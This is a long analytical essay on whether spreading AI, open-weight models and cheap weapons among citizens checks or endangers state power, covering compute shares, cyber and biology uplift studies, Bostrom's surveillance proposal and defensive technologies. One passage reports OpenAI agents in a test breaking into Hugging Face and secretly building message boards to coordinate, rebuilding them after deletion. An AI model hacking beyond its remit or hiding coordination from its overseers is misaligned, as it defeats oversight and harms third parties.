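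Most of her history, however, is about technology that the government bought. The Pentagon bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits in 1965. She wants technology companies to serve the national interest again, which may protect Americans from foreign enemies but also strengthens the state that an armed public is supposed to check.

*AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, focuses more on individual citizens. It appeared after the public had lost access to Anthropic's Fable model for 20 days, which the newsletter treats as a warning about state control. It argues that people usually defend technological freedom under the First Amendment because that is the only mainstream legal argument for making the government leave them alone. It considers the Second Amendment a better fit for AI, drones and robots, because that amendment rests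 on the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands and that the good uses will solve the problems the bad ones cause.

This is a fair statement of the arms-balance argument, but in court the First Amendment has protected software more than the Second has. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Those who challenged the controls relied on free speech, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. An AI model's parameters are harder to call speech because nobody can read them, but it is also odd to call them a weapon that a person bears.

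### Who has to be stronger than whom?

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg writes that the police and the army "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than bad actors who misuse AI. They will have more compute, so they will get more intelligence out of the same models, and sometimes they will have better models. On government tyranny, he says that superintelligence must primarily empower individuals. But the police he wants to keep ahead of criminals would also enforce a tyrant's orders.

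Both aims are possible if citizens have little power individually but a lot when many act together. Suppose a country has 100 million adults with one unit of AI power each, and a state with 10 million units. A gang of 1,000 people has a ten-thousandth of the state's power, but if more than 10 per cent of adults act together, they outmatch the state. Madison's militia worked the same way. If the state buys five times as much compute, though, more than half the adults have to join. And if the state stays at 10 million units, a faction of 15 per cent of adults could overpower an elected government.

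Getting 10 million people to act together is the problem that Granovetter and Kuran described, and AI might help with it. Personal agents could translate, plan a strike, or collect anonymous pledges to join and tell everyone once there are enough. They could do little of this if the government could read the messages or have the agents switched off. Zuckerberg therefore proposes a private mode in which not even Meta can see what users tell their agents. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every conversation, though Meta recently added an incognito mode.

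Encryption would not stop a government from ordering Meta to cut the agents off. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long favoured decentralised AI, raised the underlying problem on the day the essay appeared. He distinguished a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system, according to a survey of reactions that Shimabukuro (2026) wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude.

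Zuckerberg would also give the government an advantage over the public. He wants companies to give it unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the models are released. This is a sensible defence against criminals. But a model that can find flaws in a power station's software can also find them in a dissident's phone, and he proposes no rule limiting officials to repairs.

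He is more cautious about biological weapons. He wants companies to keep reducing the risk in their models and governments to control dangerous materials, and he would change the strategy if harmful examples emerged.

### One copy against 100,000

Suppose a citizen and the state have the same model, but the citizen can run one copy and the state can run 100,000. How much the extra copies help depends on the task, as the made-up but plausible numbers below show.

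| Task | One copy | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 2 billion messages a country sends in a day | 274 years | 1 day |
| Find a usable flaw in a program | 27 years on average | 2.4 hours on average |
| Guess a 128-bit encryption key | 5 billion billion years on average | 54 trillion years on average |

The first row is based on an assumed rate of 20,000 messages per copy per day. The work can be split among many copies, so the state can read every message on the day people write it. The citizen can't do any of this work because he has no access to other people's messages.

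In the second row, each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw on any given day. This probably overstates the state's advantage, because copies of one model tend to look in the same places and a program has a limited number of flaws. More computing can't always make up for a weaker model, either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

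Each full run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46. By Quigley's test, that makes it an amateur weapon in a rich country, where many people could afford one attempt. But a government could easily afford 100,000 attempts, which would cost $4.6 million.

The encryption row is based on each copy trying a trillion keys a second. A 128-bit key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, so the state gains little by making 100,000 times as many guesses. The citizen can cancel the state's whole advantage by making the key 17 bits longer, which takes almost no extra computation. This holds only if nobody, including a much cleverer AI, has found a mathematical shortcut for breaking the encryption.

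Equal models can therefore protect a secret against a far richer opponent. But the state doesn't have to guess the key if it can break into the phone where the message appears in plain text. Breaking into a phone means searching for flaws, and running more copies of a model helps a great deal with that search. The state also has police, courts and tax records, whereas a citizen's AI has no power to arrest an official even if it works out that he ordered an unlawful arrest.

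### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models suit the arms-balance argument better than agents on Meta's servers do, because no company or government can switch off a copy running on someone's own machine. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, thinks they could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". His yeomen resemble Harrington's independent farmers. The permanence of released models also worries safety researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model after release and that users can cheaply retrain it to get round its safeguards.

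A citizen with an open model will usually have slightly older AI than the state. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the closed one was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies keep some of their best models to themselves.

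In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag may have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October, although the two groups used different tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. These leading open models are also too large for most home computers. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier.

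A lag of a few months could matter a lot in a confrontation, because the state could use flaws that the public's tools cannot yet find. Zuckerberg's early access for governments would lengthen the state's lead. If officials got a model two months before its release and an open equivalent came out four months after it, the state would be six months ahead.

Compute is distributed much less evenly than models. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They rent much of it to others. OpenAI owns very little hardware, but in December 2025 it was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the five leading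 developers together probably used less than half of the supply, so no single developer is close to a monopoly.

OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve roughly a billion people, or one chip for every 1,150 users. A government that rented 1 per cent of OpenAI's total compute would have as much as 20 million ordinary users combined. Such differences would remain under Meta's plan, which offers everyone a free version but auctions extra compute to people who want to buy more.

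Most of this compute belongs to companies rather than governments, so a ruler would have to rent, buy or seize it. The companies could refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. But a ruler may find it easier to pressure five companies than to disarm millions of gun owners.

### Who supplies the public, and who profits?

The owner of an open model depends on somebody else to make the next one, whereas a yeoman could farm his land without anybody's permission. Alexander notes that the owner can use the model but can't improve it as a leading laboratory could. If new releases stopped, the owner's copy would still run, but within a year or so it would be well behind the state's models. Chinese companies make the strongest open models, and the Chinese government could restrict those models as it restricted drone parts for Myanmar's rebels. The other suppliers are American companies, which release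 models when it suits their business.

Meta, one of them, published a small open model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day as the essay. Casey Newton argues in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg's proposals match his company's interests. The proposals include faster permission for data centres, fewer limits on training data, and legal protection for training a model on a rival's output. Newton also reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 on political committees that fight state AI laws. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

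In July more than a hundred companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that urges the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. It argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that a few closed models would create single points of failure. Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Boyle works, invests in technology companies. Open Source Defense has an investment arm too. Anthropic did not sign, and it could gain customers if governments restricted the free models it competes with.

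This makes support from independent groups more useful, though it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but adds that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

### Would billions of holders reach a balance?

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that gets much of its money from governments, compares giving everyone powerful AI to giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he doubts that the law-abiding majority would reliably cancel out the criminals. Strategists spent careers during the Cold War working out how two nuclear powers could avoid a war, he says, and this would be far harder with billions of players. He also argues that access for all and authoritarian control are not the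 only options, because elected governments can regulate AI without monopolising it.

The Cold War comparison is imperfect, since most people have no wish to attack anyone and defenders can share what they learn. But even a tiny share of people could do too much harm. If one person in a million wanted to use AI for a serious attack, there would be 8,300 attackers worldwide. Defences that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still let about eight through. Society could withstand eight database thefts, but perhaps not eight attacks on the scale of a pandemic.

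Wroe also worries about the damage done before any balance is reached, and there is some evidence for this. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they publish the repaired code before users receive the update, so the fix itself can help attackers for a while. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, had worked backwards from such fixes to build attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

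Open models have also helped a victim defend itself. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence. According to ORF Middle East, only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models best at hacking, so for most others an open model may be the only realistic option. Hugging Face's chief executive says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as criminals can.

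Alexander expects open models to cause some expensive hacks, after which governments would panic and ban them. He would rather wait and see than ban them now, because the harm is likely to start small and the benefits could be large. If he is right about the ban, however, the public would lose this check on the state after the first serious attack.

### Control of AI itself

Giving more people AI also does little good if they can't control it. Newton's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds the power, when the holders may not be able to control what they have. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, doubts that Meta or anyone else could control something far more capable than themselves. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes him calling for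 governments to help pause advanced AI development.

Zuckerberg argues in the Meta essay that many agents with different owners, built by laboratories with different values, would check one another. The attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign for this idea. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking, and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. Those agents came from one company and were taking the same test, and agents serving rival owners might have less reason to cooperate. But if most people used the same model, their agents would share its flaws no matter whose goals they served.

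He also admits that self-improving AI could upset the balance, because it might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. He proposes devoting most of the world's compute to people's own goals and only a minority to self-improvement. By his own figure, though, a self-improving system running on 1 per cent of the compute would have slightly more intelligence than all other AI combined (100 units against 99). The plan works only if the improvements reach people's own agents quickly, or if several laboratories make the same advance at about the same time.

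Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an agent that works against them, so if billions use and scrutinise one, its makers must have succeeded in making it serve its users. That scrutiny would expose an agent that regularly cheats its owner, but not one with a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes.

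## What if the shared weapon could kill millions?

Zuckerberg would give almost everyone powerful AI, but he makes an exception for help with biological weapons. Writers on nanotechnology faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines, far smaller than a living cell, that would build products atom by atom. If they could copy themselves, one machine would become about a billion after 30 doublings. A household that owned such a factory could make weapons almost as cheaply as shoes. Some might be as destructive as the atomic bomb that Orwell imagined being as cheap as a bicycle.

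Molecular manufacturing is still hypothetical, and scientists dispute whether it is possible. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine could not control individual atoms precisely enough to build with them, partly because the atoms would stick to whatever held them. Drexler replied that living cells already contain machinery that assembles complex molecules. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and can make only a limited range of materials. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would achieve. No one has built such a system since, so the argument about nanotechnology is useful mainly because its logic applies to any cheap weapon of mass destruction.

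### Freitas on the price of resistance

Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology researcher, had already calculated how fast runaway self-copying machines could consume the Earth's plants and animals. In his essay *What Price Freedom?* (2006), he suggested that a defence that stops terrorists from using such weapons may also stop rebels from using them against a dictator. A tyrant would have better technology than any terrorist group, so people who gave up the means of resistance could be helpless against a much stronger enemy. People may therefore have to tolerate some terrorism to remain able to resist. However, this argument is weaker if resistance could lead to human extinction.

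The claim about defences is right if sensors destroy every unauthorised machine, whatever its owner's motives. A vaccine also works no matter who releases the disease, but it doesn't stop anyone from organising a strike or firing a rifle. Some defences also depend on the public's help. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years, and the FBI caught him in 1996 after his brother recognised his writing. People are more willing to report a murderer than a rebel they admire, so police who rely on tips will find it harder to catch popular rebels. Automated surveillance would remove much of this difference.

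Freitas is probably right that a tyrant would have better technology, but this also counts against his conclusion. If the tyrant's technology is good enough, rebels will lose even with the weapons that terrorists could get, and the public will have put up with terrorism without gaining protection against tyranny.

Whether the danger is worth accepting depends on how much the weapons reduce the risk of tyranny. Suppose a tyranny would kill 20 million people, and leaving the weapons in circulation cuts the chance of one this century from 10 to 5 per cent. That would save a million lives on average, but terrorists who used the weapons to kill 10,000 people a year would cancel out the gain over the century. Freitas's defenders could reply that tyranny also ruins the lives of those it doesn't kill. But the 5-point reduction is a guess, and the historical evidence gives no reason to expect one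 that large.

The comparison is very different if the weapon could cause extinction. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people means 83 million expected deaths, even without counting later generations. Extinction is also permanent, whereas people may one day overthrow a tyranny. A tyranny that AI kept in power indefinitely would be harder to compare with extinction, and someone who thought the two equally bad might accept some risk of extinction to avoid it. Even then, it would make sense to try less dangerous kinds of resistance first.

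### Bostrom's easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is more worried about the terrorists. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. The urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

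Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered a way to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could ask other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have to tell them the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the people it dismissed would wonder why, and some would work it out. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, the government might ban glass and enforce the ban with paid informers, police raids and executions on the spot. That is Bostrom's optimistic version, and in his pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

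Spreading this weapon brings about the tyranny it is supposed to prevent, and frightened citizens would probably support that tyranny. Bostrom expects that after losing several cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The crude software in the earlier example, which helped a dictator find the organisers of a revolt, produced about the same ratio.

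Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of over half the world's output for more than a decade. He doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

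A weapon can cause a global catastrophe even if it isn't easy for everyone to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions, only one such team would need to succeed.

### Surveillance as the remedy

Ordinary deterrence would not stop what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He guesses that halving their number would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon would be enough. To protect against such weapons in general, states would have to intercept almost anyone who started preparing an attack.

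Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Every country would have to take part, or plotters could work in one that refused. He therefore also wants some form of global governance that could compel reluctant states to join.

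Both remedies could help a tyrant. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. No free country would be left to flee to or learn from. He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate. This would help only if no single group could seize control of them all. He notes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

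Bostrom would prefer to have the surveillance system ready before it is needed, since a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. But a system kept in reserve is also ready for the next ruler to use. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that Bostrom's case for mass surveillance depends on a weapon of this kind existing. Bostrom also leaves open whether surveillance would be desirable given all its drawbacks.

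Critics question how likely such a weapon is and how many people would use it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but a few may be enough. Some people do have the motive, but so far they have lacked the ability. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to obtain both nuclear and biological weapons. Its biological attacks failed, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed far fewer people than a working biological weapon could have.

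### What happens as the number of holders grows

If N people each have an independent chance p of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the table, p is one in a million.

| Holders | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | more than 99.99% |

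If each of America's nearly 400 million private guns had a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in a year, guns would kill about 400 people annually, far fewer than they do now. If each use killed a million people instead of one, the annual death toll would exceed the country's population.

For a million holders to be as safe as a thousand, each of the million would have to be a thousand times less likely to use the weapon. A laboratory might achieve part of this reduction by checking its staff's backgrounds, but nobody can screen the whole public that carefully.

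Independence means that knowing one holder's decision doesn't help you predict another's. Real people's decisions are unlikely to be independent, because a war, a popular cult or a shared software fault could affect many holders at once. Suppose each holder has a one in 10,000 chance of using the weapon during a crisis, which occurs in one year out of 100, and no chance otherwise. Each holder's average chance is still one in a million a year, but the chance that at least one of a million holders uses the weapon in a given year falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. About 100 holders would use it in a crisis year, so the average is still one use a year. Copycats are a different problem, because they don't change the chance of a first attack but make others likely to follow it.

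The calculation also treats every holder as equally likely to use the weapon. The first thousand holders may be government scientists who have passed security checks, while the last thousand may include people who wanted the weapon so they could use it. If so, the danger grows faster than the number of holders.

Supporters of shared weapons could object that holders deter one another. If deterrence halved each person's chance of using the weapon, the yearly risk with a million holders would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. The risk would have to fall much further to be acceptable, but the people most likely to attack don't mind dying, so they are hard to deter.

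### Monopoly or a threat from below?

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is an online exchange between Felix, who works on limiting the spread of dangerous AI, and a reader who came to nearly opposite conclusions. Felix expects advanced AI to make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and he expects the cost of training AI of any given ability to fall every year. The longer governments wait to stop the spread, the more intrusive they will have to be.

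He doubts that defences could keep up. He says that starting two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several, and that an enemy can bypass an expensive missile shield by sending a bomb in a shipping container. Mutual deterrence may work between two powers, but it breaks down as more people hold the weapons. He therefore thinks the only realistic course is for a central authority, probably the United States and China together, to get the most powerful AI first and keep its dangerous abilities from everyone else. The public could still use AI for medicine and other peaceful purposes.

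Felix admits that this would put everyone else at the mercy of a few people, but he thinks most might live well. AI could create so much wealth that even a slightly generous ruler could keep everybody comfortable at little cost to himself. If other members of the elite wanted to get rid of the poor, the generous ones could threaten them with the same weapons, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the far stronger United States.

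The reader replies that rulers also enjoy having power over others, and that many of them want this more than they want to be generous. The reader adds that the masses were always economically useful, but this alone did not protect them: "You can be mining for diamonds and still be a slave." They gained political power once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, because they could then threaten the powerful. On this view, cheap offence-dominant weapons are desirable if they let a handful of people harm the strongest power but not defeat it. North Korea shows what happens when a government has a nuclear deterrent and its citizens have nothing comparable to use against it.

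Both writers assume that people get better treatment if they can threaten harm. Felix relies on such threats to protect generous members of the elite from the others, but doesn't explain why ordinary people could safely do without that protection. His critic is right to press this point, because people whose comfort depends on a ruler's kindness still live under a tyranny.

The critic's historical argument is weaker. Frederick the Great's soldiers and the American rebels both used muskets, and people have often won rights by refusing to work or fight. British workers could strike, whereas a slave in a diamond mine lacks power mainly because he can't refuse to work. Automation would make refusal less effective, which gives the critic a better argument than the one about knights.

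They also disagree about what future weapons will do. The critic thinks that biological weapons are too slow for a terrorist cell to defeat an army and that drones can stop other drones. Felix thinks one weapon that nobody can defend against would be enough to end civilisation. If Felix is right, the critic's own condition fails, because the weapons would do much more than harm the powerful. The case for a monopoly is much less urgent if the critic is right.

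### Can a threat to one's neighbours deter a ruler?

A rifle or an armed drone can threaten an official without killing everyone in his town, but a contagious disease can't. The ruler may be among the safest people in the country, with a guarded shelter and the first doses of any vaccine. In the earlier model, the threat of such a weapon deters him only to the extent that he expects to lose something he values, and a tyrant may not value his subjects' lives much. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. He may have been bluffing, but a rebel who threatened to kill Mao's subjects could not have relied on that.

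The threat is also hard to believe. A rebel who wants to free his neighbours has little reason to kill them, so a ruler can expect him to back down. The ruler might believe a fanatic, but a fanatic may attack no matter what the ruler does. Deterrence requires the holder to promise to use the weapon if the ruler becomes a tyrant, and only then. When a million people hold it separately, nobody can make that promise for all of them.

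This gives even a decent ruler a reason to disarm the public. Suppose he counts a single use of the weapon as a loss of 100, and with a million holders, the chance of at least one use in a year is 63 per cent, however well he governs. If he leaves them alone, his expected loss is 63. If he confiscates nearly all the weapons, he loses 5 through the repression and may face a revolt. Even if the revolt has a 30 per cent chance of overthrowing him, which he also counts as a loss of 100, his expected loss is only about 35. He would therefore disarm people even if he had no wish to oppress them. If he cared too little about an attack to prevent it, the weapon would not deter him from tyranny either.

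A small number of accountable holders might do better. If 50 elected state governments each had a one-in-a-million chance of using the weapon in a year, the chance that any of them used it would be about 0.005 per cent a year. They could also promise restraint with more authority than scattered individuals, as in Madison's plan for the militia. But each government could blackmail the others, and a local tyrant could use the weapon to stay in power. One in a million may also be far too low for governments in a crisis, because each might have reason to strike first.

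### Does AI make mass killing easier?

A biological weapon made with AI's help is a more immediate concern than molecular manufacturing. AI systems score well on written biology tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But laboratory work also requires practical skills, and a beginner may not notice when the AI is wrong.

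Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters switched off. Both groups had eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled the steps needed to make a virus but involved nothing dangerous. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest trial of its kind.

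Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. But the AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

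So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the main sequence, a trial this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The result makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but doesn't rule out a moderate one. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, including getting materials and setting up a laboratory.

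Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the AI often gave wrong advice. The AI's mistakes therefore held beginners back, along with their lack of practical skill, and newer models that make fewer mistakes might help them more.

In a separate test on computers, Zhang and colleagues found that AI made beginners about four times as accurate on biology questions. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that their accuracy rose from 5 to 17 per cent, so they still got most answers wrong. Neither result shows what a current model could do for a beginner in a laboratory.

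*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices, because experts are likely to benefit first. In the many-holders calculation, AI that helped only experts might add thousands of potential holders, while AI that made beginners competent could add millions, though each expert would be more likely to succeed.

Developers already treat the danger as serious enough to need special safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models the company released in July as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, that rating meant a model could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, also met the High threshold, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. He doubts that the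 model deserves the top rating, "Critical", but isn't certain.

Independent testers found little sign of a sudden jump in capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, but with mixed changes from earlier models. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that two outside experts in pandemic science judged it weak at devising new threats from open-ended prompts. Tests like these are better at measuring what a model can do than how many people could use it to cause harm.

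In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company described five cases, which don't establish that any of the scientists intended to make a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required Anthropic to act. As of October, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started or carried out a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

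Anthropic could block these users because they were running Claude through its service, but no company could have blocked them from using an open-weight model on their own computers. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology, as they do in hacking, then before the end of 2027 an open model may be able to give a dangerous user any help that the best closed models can give today.

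## Can protection be shared without sharing the means of attack?

Nobody can withdraw an open model that helps people make biological weapons, but a country can prepare for the attacks. Good preparation would also weaken the case for mass surveillance. Buterin (2023) argues in *My techno-optimism* that faster vaccines would reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease, and a more secure internet would reduce the need to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker. Bostrom expected the public to accept very harsh policing after losing several cities, but if d/acc works, the public may never become frightened enough to accept it.

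Buterin wrote the essay in reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to choose which kinds to speed up. For physical defence, he thinks missile shields matter less than infrastructure that keeps working in a war, such as satellite internet and tools for living without long supply chains. Biological defence includes air filters, cheap tests, and vaccines that local factories can make from published instructions. Cyber defence includes encryption, secure phones, and proofs that let people show they are citizens without revealing who they are. He uses "info-defense" for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. His main example is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users across the political spectrum approve it.

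Buterin wants people to control these tools themselves because he fears that AI could let a few hundred officials, or even five, rule a whole country. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds that spreading powerful technology without favouring defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. Central control is risky too, because the central authority may itself be the danger. He cites Covid, which he thinks government-funded research may have caused, though scientists still dispute this.

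Buterin's favourite historical example is Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and the cantons hold much of the power. But defence helps whoever controls it. Castles protected barons rather than their peasants, and jammers protected Myanmar's army. Buterin also rejects the castle as a model, so ordinary people would have to own the defences.

### Active shields and locked factories

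In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed defending against self-copying machines with "active shields", automated systems that would find and destroy dangerous machines much as white blood cells attack germs. An early text from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presents regulation mainly as a way to gain time for building such protection, on the assumption that somebody will eventually evade any regulation.

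A shield that could destroy any hostile machine would also be a powerful weapon. Nanotechnology Now describes active shields as weapons of mass destruction under the control of non-human intelligences, and warns of computer errors and malicious intent. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil thought defenders would need self-copying machines of their own. If so, defenders would have to build much the same technology as attackers.

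Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes making shields safer by dividing them among several powers. Sensors would collect encrypted data, and people would see it only if it met conditions agreed beforehand, as a sniffer dog reacts to explosives and ignores everything else in a suitcase. Each part of the system would watch the others, and if one attacked without cause, the rest would shut it down together. With five equal members, a rogue would be outnumbered four to one. But if one member held 60 per cent of the total force, the others could not stop it. The United States and China would have to give up much of their military power to make the members equal.

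Governments can also drop the safeguards. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, worked on ThinThread, a prototype that would decrypt a person's data only after a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. Another danger is that if one country is about to deploy its shield first, its rivals have a reason to attack before it does. Foresight Institute has no simple answer to this. It fears that an active shield is "itself a permanent military takeover", but expects something worse if nobody tries.

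In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) propose nanofactories with built-in restrictions. Anyone could own one, about the size of a microwave oven, but it would need a central controller's permission to make each product. It could also disable itself permanently if its owner disconnected it. Designers could invent freely using ready-made billion-atom blocks, which are too big to build another nanofactory from. Phoenix and Treder want wide access partly for safety, because people who can't get a legal factory have more reason to develop or buy an unrestricted one.

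They think engineers could make the lock virtually unbreakable. It would have to be, because they also say a factory might copy itself in an hour. If one owner broke the lock, and that factory and its copies each made another every hour, there would be nearly 17 million unlocked factories after a day, given enough raw material.

The controller is a bigger problem for anyone worried about tyranny. Whoever ran it would know where every factory was, could refuse to let the opposition make radios, and could switch off all of a rebellious city's factories at once. Households that depended on the factories for clothes and tools would be easier to rule than before.

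### Encryption, repairs, clean air and drone defence

Defences that already exist are easier to judge than hypothetical ones.

| Defence | Can citizens run it? | Does it protect them from their own government? | Does it convert easily to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes, on an ordinary phone | Yes, unless officials get into the phone | Somewhat: criminals use it to hide and to lock victims' files |
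| Software repair | Partly, though most people rely on the maker's updates | Yes, against hacking | Yes, because attackers also look for flaws |
| Filters, masks and tests | Yes, at home | Hardly | No |
| Drone defence | Nets and microphones, but often not jammers | A little | Nets do not, but interceptor drones do |

Encryption comes closest to what d/acc promises, since a poor dissident can use the same kind as a government ministry, but he usually depends on a company to supply it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest protection for cloud backups after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.

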